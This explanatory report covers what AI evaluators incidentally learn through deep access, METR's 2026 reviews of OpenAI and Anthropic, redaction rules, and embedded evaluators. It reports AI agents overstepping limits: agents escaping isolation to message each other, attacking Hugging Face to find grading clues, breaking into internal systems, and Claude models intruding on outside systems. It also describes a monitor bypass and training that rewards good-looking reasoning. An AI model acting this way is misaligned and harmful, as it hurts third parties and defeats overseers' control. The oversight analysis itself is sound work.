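# What evaluators incidentally learn when given deep access to AI systems

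## What deep access shows an evaluator besides what it came for

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, let outside organisations test those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Until recently, evaluators worked much as customers do, sending the model questions over the internet and reading its replies. Some now see much more than the replies. In the summer of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved in a security incident by working through about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning.

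Deep access means access, beyond ordinary use of a model, to its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the model does), its raw reasoning, its training data, or the company's logs, internal documents and staff. A collateral discovery is something an evaluator learns outside the question it set out to answer. Redwood Research says the extent of the security breach was outside its investigation, so anything its staff learned about that from the transcripts would be a collateral discovery.

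Evaluators want deep access partly because a model that suspects a test may behave differently from usual. According to Apollo Research (2026), a primary way to detect that suspicion is to read the reasoning in which the model mentions it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company, whose internal tools may have broader permissions than the product it sells. Legal pressure for such access is also starting to build. Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Companies resist model access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho,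 2026) describes the conflict as unresolved.

### What each kind of material gives away

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the company, but much more limited access can also reveal details of its design. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but all the score lists the model can produce lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. An evaluator who collects enough of these lists can count the independent directions among them to find *h*, the model's internal width, which companies often keep secret. The evaluator would have to do this calculation deliberately, but may already have the data for it after requesting log-probabilities (the same scores on a common scale) only to get steadier test results. *Expanding External Access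 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) names this as a risk of partial access, and warns that an evaluator with activations and gradients, the model's internal signals, might recover some of the parameters themselves.

Training data shows which sources the company used and in what proportions, which contractors supplied them, and how staff filtered out duplicates and junk. It also contains whatever was in those sources, including people's names and copyrighted books.

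Deep access also lets an evaluator read a model's logs, including its chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons before answering or acting. Companies treat long stretches of this text as confidential. Lucas Sato of METR has said that the public version of METR's GPT-5 evaluation left out some longer extracts, though none of the redactions affected its conclusions. An agent's log also records the commands the agent ran and the contents of the files it opened, which are the company's files if the agent worked inside the company.

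Evaluators see users' chats when they look for bad behaviour in models already on the market. In one method, software grades huge numbers of real users' conversations and people read a small sample of them. The privacy problem predates chatbots. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of an audit for lending discrimination, which might require personal data about the loan applicants.

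Access to internal messages and conversations with staff is the hardest to limit to what an evaluation needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) discusses embedded evaluators, outsiders who work on the company's premises or systems, often for weeks or months. A single messaging channel can mix safety discussion with personal information and business strategy. Evaluators also overhear conversations, and employees may tell them informally what they have not told their managers.

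Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rank such material by the damage a leak would do. From least to most damaging, the order is organisation charts and policies, written procedures, interviews and incident records, and then weights and system logs. This order is sensible for guarding against theft, but for accidental learning, interviews and messages should probably rank higher because, unlike weights, they can contain gossip.

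### Five kinds of discovery

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A leaked training recipe hurts the company that paid for it, and a leaked list of prompts that defeat a safety filter may hurt other people too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that people who review several companies can carry tacit knowledge from one to the next without meaning to. Keeping a trade secret confidential usually harms nobody, because the public has no claim on details such as a data mix, but there are exceptions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that a configuration error had tied rewards partly to the model's scratchpad, where it writes its reasoning, in 8% of training episodes. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring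 it. People who rely on that monitoring therefore need to know about the error, even though it is a training detail.

When an evaluator sees personal data, the people at risk are almost never part of the evaluation. A user can lose a job or a marriage over a leaked chat. Privacy rules often include purpose limitation, which bars anyone who obtains information for one purpose from using it for another. Under such a rule, an evaluator who reads chats to study deception may not mine them for market research. But an evaluator's silence can also hurt the people whose data is exposed. If an evaluator finds medical records in a training set and tells no one, the patients never hear of it, and outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model through ordinary queries.

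Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers, or material prepared for litigation, from courts and opponents. It exists so that people can be frank with their lawyers. A company can lose this right, often by showing the material to an outsider. An evaluator is an outsider, so merely reading the material may harm the company. Withholding it can hurt people with a claim against the company, but the law has already decided that they must generally do without it. They can still seek the underlying facts, such as whether a monitor failed, even if a lawyer wrote a memo about them.

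Timing matters most when an evaluator finds a security weakness. Stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and leaked keys can stay valid for months. If news of a weakness spreads before it is fixed, it helps attackers harm the company and its customers. If the evaluator says nothing, an attacker may find the weakness anyway and harm the same people. The obvious course is to immediately tell the people who can fix it, and nobody else until they have. This is harder when the weakness is in another firm's software.

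The last kind is illegal material or misconduct, such as images of abuse in a dataset, a user planning violence, or managers lying to investors. Concealing it harms current and future victims. Spreading it can also harm them, since each new copy of an abuse image harms the victim again, and it can ruin someone falsely accused or expose an employee who confided in the evaluator. The evaluator may also not get to choose whether to disclose what it has learned. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that, depending on the law and the evaluator's role, it may have a duty to report, or a court may demand its records.

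### How much an evaluator sees at each level

Two papers from January 2026 define scales for depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and higher levels require more access.

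| Level | What the evaluator receives (each level adds to the one before) | Likely to come along with it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions of the model, chain of thought, safety filters on or off; outline of training topics and safeguards | How the model reasons; what it says unfiltered |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, tool settings, test methods | Clues to architecture; ways round the safeguards |
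| AL3 | Activations, gradients, the filters themselves; dataset breakdown, full internal test reports, rules on employee access | Data recipes, hazardous test material, internal security arrangements |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months: queries, chain of thought, organisation chart, company statements, interviews with key staff | Little that the company did not select |
| AAL-2 | Months: samples of logs, parts of the training data, past incidents, decision records, interviews across departments | Personal data, lawyers' remarks on incidents, staff grievances |
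| AAL-3 | Years: full model access, training data, safety-related internal messages as staff write them, authority to examine any system | Whatever else staff discuss in the same threads |
| AAL-4 | Continuous: tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The same, seen by more people at moments nobody prepared for |

The scales do not match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include raw scores at their lowest level, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues do not include full access to them until AL3. The upper levels were not yet in use when the papers came out. No outside evaluator had piloted full access to a closed model's internals, and Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment began soon.

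Neither team measured accidental learning, but it almost certainly grows as access deepens. At AAL-1 the company chooses most of what the auditor sees, which screens out much of the incidental material. At AAL-3 the auditor chooses, over several years and with help from subcontractors. The growth is steeper on the AAL scale because that scale includes access to the organisation, whereas AL3 exposes a model's internals but doesn't let evaluators sit in on meetings.

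A wider mandate, however, brings some incidental discoveries within the audit's scope. A security hole that an AAL-1 auditor finds by accident is something an AAL-3 auditor is supposed to look for. The customer's name and the lawyer's remark remain incidental at every level.

More access does not always produce a better audit, either. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out three audit tasks and varied how much of the audited model each could see. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring unfairness between groups. In detecting lies by four language models, the first level of access to the hidden layers brought most of the gain, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Evaluators may therefore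 be able to avoid some accidental learning with little loss to the audit. The experiments varied only access to the model, though, and nobody has run equivalent experiments for documents or interviews.

### One transcript, four places to put a rule

Suppose a company asks an evaluator to check only whether its monitoring system flags AI agents that stray beyond their assigned tasks. It hands over 500 transcripts. In one, an agent is repairing a broken billing report. The agent searches the company's shared files for the cause, and the transcript records everything it opens. One file gives the proportions of synthetic and human-written text in the current training run. A support ticket names a customer who disputes a bill, and a company lawyer has written below it that the customer would probably win in court. A settings file contains a live password to the billing database. Finally, the agent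 notes in its reasoning that the report broke because the same revenue appears in two quarters, and that the second entry dates from the day before a board meeting.

None of this answers the evaluator's question, except perhaps the password, since an agent that went looking for it may have strayed.

A rule can require the transcript to be cleaned of sensitive material before anyone reads it. Software is good at finding passwords, which tend to have recognisable formats, and fairly good at finding names. A search for the lawyers' names would catch the comment, but no search term finds a hint of fraud. Cleaning also takes staff time and can destroy evidence. If the password is blacked out, the evaluator may not notice that the agent reached it. If the company does the cleaning, it can remove the revenue entry, perhaps honestly, as financial data outside the scope. Some designs have a program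 do the first reading in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read.

The second point is during reading, when the company can require the evaluator to work on a company laptop in a supervised room, with every action logged and no copies taken out. They can also agree on a stopping rule under which an evaluator who sees a lawyer's name closes the file and tells a designated person. This rule suits the lawyer's comment, because the name alerts the evaluator to stop. It is useless for the training proportions, because by the time the evaluator recognises them as a secret, the evaluator knows them. Supervision may also reveal the fraud suspicion to the company almost as soon as the evaluator forms it, if the company logs which pages the evaluator lingers on.

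Third, rules can limit how evaluators later use what they learn. These include confidentiality agreements, purpose limitation and cooling-off periods, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest for evaluators who might join a competitor. (Certain senior US bank examiners already face a one-year bar on paid work for banks they supervised.) Such rules can't make evaluators forget what they saw, but they are almost the only protection available for the training proportions. The evaluator should instead report the password as live and let the company change it, because checking that it works would mean logging in, which no sensible agreement would allow. The revenue entry is harder to handle, because a strict purpose limitation would forbid the evaluator to take it to a regulator, and perhaps even to the board. The evidence is also thin, since the agent may have misread the file or the second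 entry may be a clumsy correction, and the evaluator is not an accountant.

The fourth point is publication. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would give the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Material clearly outside the scope could also be removed, provided its absence hides no serious safety concern. All five items could then be left out of the public report, and it would still be honest about monitoring. That is the right result for the training detail, the customer, the lawyer and the password. The revenue entry would be left out too, and whether anyone outside the company heard of it would depend on how the evaluator's agreement and the law treat fraud.

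## METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic: who decides what is published

METR is best known for estimating the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2025 it has also checked AI companies' own arguments that their models are safe, which means reading documents the public never sees. In each of these reviews, the company had some say over METR's text before publication, though how much varied a lot. METR has had to find ways to tell readers about things it could not print.

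### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score them.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI let three outsiders conduct. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about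 $400,000.

The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out. It ended with about 1,300, all with raw reasoning and most very long, plus a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had cut off access to that model, and said it had done so even for its own researchers.

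Much of the data came late. On August 3 the team proposed a broader set of transcripts, and offered to go ahead without them if it could tell readers what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without them, since collecting the data would take time. Four days later the team submitted a draft warning that its transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to study a much fuller set. The final collection covers a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board that week. OpenAI may simply have needed the extra days, but the prospect of that warning being published probably helped, and an evaluator can apply that pressure only while it is able to publish its caveats.

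OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on the second. Within those dates the team could answer seven agreed questions, about matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out a good deal:

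- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May
- their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13
- whether they used the same board to hack anyone besides Hugging Face
- whether the episode belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
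- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned fixes

OpenAI's copy of the message board ran to July 19, so the investigators held six days of messages from a period they had agreed not to investigate. They cut off their graphs at July 13. They also ran an automated search for other organisations that the agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face. As far as they could tell from a quick reading, it found no other major target apart from OpenAI itself. According to a footnote, it was out of scope to "discuss" whether the agents hacked targets unconnected with that attack. Another footnote uses "assess" where this one uses "discuss". The difference matters because a team barred only from discussing a question might know the answer, unlike a team barred from assessing it.

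In practice, the team seems to have been able to publish a fact outside the scope if it was already public. The report includes several OpenAI researchers' statements that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, which bears directly on the excluded question about a wider pattern. OpenAI had already described those boards in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. But when the team listed the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts, it left out the ones naming outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. This omission harms the firms that run those services unless somebody has told them privately.

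### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could outline the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The team sent OpenAI at least six versions of its report between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments or redactions. Both published their reports on August 26. The team had not seen OpenAI's report on the incident before then, although the team's work had informed it.

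The investigators wrote part of a draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to their ordinary accounts, with some supporting material, on the morning after the first visit. This is a good way to prevent leaks, but it makes the account less accurate. The investigators added some anecdotes after they had left, when they could no longer check them against the transcripts. In one place they recall seeing many similar passages that they had not collected. They also admit that they no longer remember some of their early searches.

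Most of the redactions the authors describe concern trade secrets. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' working environments restarted, as well as parts of some agents' names. Under one chart, the authors warn that they may have rounded the counts "in some way that we are intentionally not describing".

OpenAI set a separate limit on quotations from the raw reasoning. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The team paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to mark a paraphrase and angle brackets for parts they were unsure they had understood. A numerical limit is crude, but it let the investigators choose the thirty passages, whereas a company making the choice could drop the most embarrassing ones. Paraphrase still loses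 something, and the team left out at least one passage because it was not among the thirty and they did not trust their reading of it enough to reword it.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the evaluator says whether anything removed from the public version mattered to its conclusions. METR says that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR tried to agree with OpenAI on wording for each gap. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused every description of it, METR would have had to change the statement, so readers would still have known that something important was missing.

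The statement is useful, but readers can infer less from it than they might think. Suppose one of the 1,300 transcripts had contained the suspicious revenue entry from the earlier example, and OpenAI had removed it from the draft. The statement could have stayed the same, because a company's accounts have no bearing on why its agents attacked Hugging Face. A removal counts as important only if it affects the report's conclusions, and those depend on the scope, which OpenAI strongly influenced. The statement would also be the same if the investigators had seen the entry and never written it down.

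An evaluator could add a second line to its statement, certifying that no out-of-scope removal hides a serious safety concern. Charnock, Williams and colleagues set this condition for such removals. Companies would probably resist the addition, because a refusal to certify would start rumours that nobody could check.

The redaction statement covers deletions, but a company can also influence a report through comments. OpenAI gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that a painful experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. There is no reason to doubt them, but a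 redaction statement would not show whether a sentence had been softened.

Critics objected that a team of three was too small, that the dates and questions covered were too narrow, and that the missing model was too important to leave out. They also pointed out that METR's future access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Some wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary. To its credit, OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running, and twice invited the team back when the data proved insufficient.

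The critics have a stronger case about scope than about redaction. The redacted material, as the authors describe it, would mostly interest a competitor. But the scope excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which many people would consider at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face.

### When a model does the reading

The three investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran twelve searches across the whole collection, each for a particular kind of behaviour, and did not have time to read much of the output from several of them.

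It is not obvious what the investigators learned from the transcripts. If an analysis agent processed a transcript containing a stranger's medical record, and perhaps quoted the record in a long document that nobody opens, it is unclear whether METR knows about the record. Most rules on confidential information assume that a person knows the information and can therefore be told to report it or keep quiet about it.

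Using a model to read a company's secrets is in one way safer than using a person. Reading does not change the model's weights, so it retains nothing for later tasks unless someone saves the output or later trains a model on it. Because the team used OpenAI's model, OpenAI's secrets did not have to pass through a competitor's servers, but OpenAI could in principle see every question the investigators put to the model.

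The thousand pages of saved output are the weak point because, like any other documents, a thief could steal them or a court could demand them, and they may repeat secrets that no person has noticed. The sensible rule is to treat a model's notes as the evaluator's own records as soon as the model writes them. It is harder to say whether an organisation is legally "aware" of something that only its software has read. The answer may depend on how easily a person could have found it.

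A model is also less likely than a person to notice things it was not told to look for. The twelve searches were for behavior like tampering with transcripts or deceiving humans, and none of them would have matched false accounts. The team did ask one agent to look for anything interesting. It found some good examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Anyone who gets a report of fraud from such a search should read the underlying passage before accusing anybody.

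The investigators also worry about the opposite error. In one case, an analysis agent described how another agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic also had trouble with automated transcript review. In July 2026, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, it announced that its Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents during security tests. The scan relied on AI agents to decide where to look, and it missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set by accident in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened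 the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Anthropic's unredacted reports

Anthropic publishes reports, with some passages removed, arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has read fuller versions of several of these reports.

The first such arrangement was in some ways the best. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, and that Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the published reasons held up, whether the balance with the public interest was fair, and whether any removal affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions, which covered, for example, how Anthropic filters training data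 and how its models differ between generations, to be small, properly marked and justified on balance. METR asked for a summary of the redacted evidence that one model was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic added some detail.

Readers learn more from this than from a statement about METR's own text, because the evaluator has compared the public document with the private one and can confirm how they differ.

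In the same review, a routine question from METR led Anthropic to reconsider what it believed about its own training. METR had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, some of them about whether training had rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could publish its questions and describe this change of mind, but it could not publish Anthropic's full answers. Anthropic later released more on the subject itself.

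At first, only a small group within METR could see the pilot material, but METR later let other core staff learn about the report and the review. METR also reused material from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. For the March review, Anthropic had given METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reused evidence included five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal Anthropic review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

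Under a strict purpose limitation, METR would have needed permission to reuse this information. METR told readers what it had reused, and Anthropic, which could have vetoed the review, allowed it to be published. No one appears to have been harmed. The alternative would have been to ask reviewers to assess a model while ignoring what they had learned about it two months before.

In its May review, METR also identified a mistake that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this threshold, after following up with five who had at first answered differently. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant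 problem with the evidence, and published the criticism while Anthropic still had its veto. METR also wrote a second version of the review that took account of the correction it expected Anthropic to make, but advised readers to use the first, which contains the criticism.

### Four competitors, one evaluator

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, which is harder than reusing one company's information in another review of the same company. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI and how fast progress was going.

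METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a repost of METR's announcement, each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. An approval right keeps a fact private until the company agrees to release it, whereas a redaction right lets it be published unless the company objects. Approval is safer for accidental discoveries like a customer's name, which a reviewer might miss in a long draft. It is worse for anything the company would rather not discuss, because the company can keep it private without giving a reason.

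Separate private reports keep the competitors' secrets apart, but METR's staff still remember what they learn at each company. Someone who has seen how one company measures its progress will ask the next company better questions. Much of an experienced evaluator's value comes from this, so a ban on reusing anything would be unworkable. A narrower rule could let evaluators carry over methods and suspicions but no figures or technical details, though nobody could fully enforce that either. Holding four companies' secrets in one nonprofit also makes it an attractive target, and METR (2026) has reported two security incidents of its own.

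### From veto to redaction

In its May review, METR wrote that it wanted to limit companies to redactions and end their general right of veto. Anthropic moved in that direction on October 15, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, states that the team has six members, works on company hardware, and can publish its risk analysis without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic says it uses evaluators in this way because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to read it and share evidence and conclusions.

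Five days later METR published a review done under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

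Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, so the redaction summary statement is about as clean as such a statement can be. However, the examples that changed the reviewers' minds are still secret because Anthropic removed them from its own report. A reader who saw only the redaction statement could easily conclude that nothing important was missing. The reviewers told readers which way the hidden evidence pointed, which was the most useful thing they could do without publishing it.

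METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) came out of a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

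*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was, and noticing this required access to both versions.

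The terms of the main reviews compare as follows.

| Review | The company's power over METR's text | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, October 2025 | Review before publication, informally understood to be a check for leaks | Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Approval of non-public evidence, no editorial control | A statement on important redactions, covering all four |
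| METR on Anthropic, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, thirty raw excerpts | Important gaps marked in the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Important redactions described |

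A company without a veto can no longer suppress a verdict it dislikes, but it can still remove much of the evidence, since nearly everything an evaluator learns through deep access is non-public. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks this is a serious problem. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. A financial auditor can check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't develop such methods and have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

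Her argument is much stronger for some secrets than for others. Researchers can probably manage without Anthropic's data mix, but they have a much better claim to the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring, or at least to redacted versions. If even redacted versions are too risky, a second evaluator could read the same examples and publish its own opinion of them. Anthropic is already working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

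## Evaluators embedded at OpenAI: three dismissals and the contracts that followed

METR's new team at Anthropic grew out of a promise by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. According to Charnock and colleagues, he wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft voiced general support.

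Such access lets evaluators test models earlier in development. Evaluators had mostly tested models shortly before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier, during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this. Access can also reveal weaknesses that are invisible from outside. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify agents' traffic and become much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Companies have good reason to worry that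 such knowledge could spread.

### What the evaluators asked for

On September 18 an association of evaluators published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. Each company should have several evaluators, who should be independent of the company, open about their methods and terms, safe from retaliation, and given the same access as the company's "highly privileged employees".

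The access would exclude sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, so evaluators would come across much less personal data than they do now. Companies could redact reports only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. They could not redact something just because it was embarrassing or legally privileged. A company that accepted these terms would therefore need to keep its lawyers' memos away from evaluators, because it often could not remove them from a report later.

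The signatories also wanted the redaction process to be "time-limited". They probably meant that a company must request redactions by a deadline. If they meant that redactions should expire, the rule would work for security holes, which the company can fix, but not for medical records, which remain private.

The signatories wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliation for "discovering information" that a company found unflattering. They also wanted staff to speak candidly with evaluators, one to one, but did not ask for the same protection for employees who might supply such information.

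### Three dismissals

That omission mattered three weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

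The researchers had posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

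Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator can still pass on something that the company's rules forbid. A company can also have a real rule and enforce it only against people whose candour it dislikes. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the information was, who received it and whether anyone had authorised its release. OpenAI did not say, and Korbak says it gave him no details either. The three cases may not rest on the same conduct. Korbak's concerned METR, Balesni's work involved other companies, and ABC News reports no separate allegation against Wang. In ABC News's report, neither side blames METR.

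Besides the confidentiality agreements that restrain an evaluator, the threat of dismissal restrains the staff who talk to it. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, an evaluator could still get every document it was promised but learn less. Staff would probably cut back on informal remarks first.

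OpenAI needs some rule here, since employees can't be free to give evaluators anything at all. But the rule should be clear enough for staff to follow in the middle of a conversation. One option is to permit honest answers to an authorised evaluator's questions and make the evaluator responsible for keeping them confidential. An employee who volunteered an unrelated trade secret would still be breaking the rule.

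### The negotiations over secrets

Four days after OpenAI's statement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) cited two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. This was in tension with the September pledges. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

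The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Observers would make it harder to copy a secret document. But they would also hear the evaluators' questions, so the company would learn what the evaluators suspected long before it saw a draft. Few employees will complain about their managers while a colleague takes notes. A camera in the reading room and a log of opened files would deter copying with fewer drawbacks, provided the evaluators could hold interviews in private.

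The bar on working at two companies is easier to defend. METR has since arranged work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if the companies did adopt the bar, it must apply to individuals and not to whole organisations. Applying it to individuals is sensible, although it is expensive for a small nonprofit, which then needs a separate team for each company. It also leaves open what those teams tell each other.

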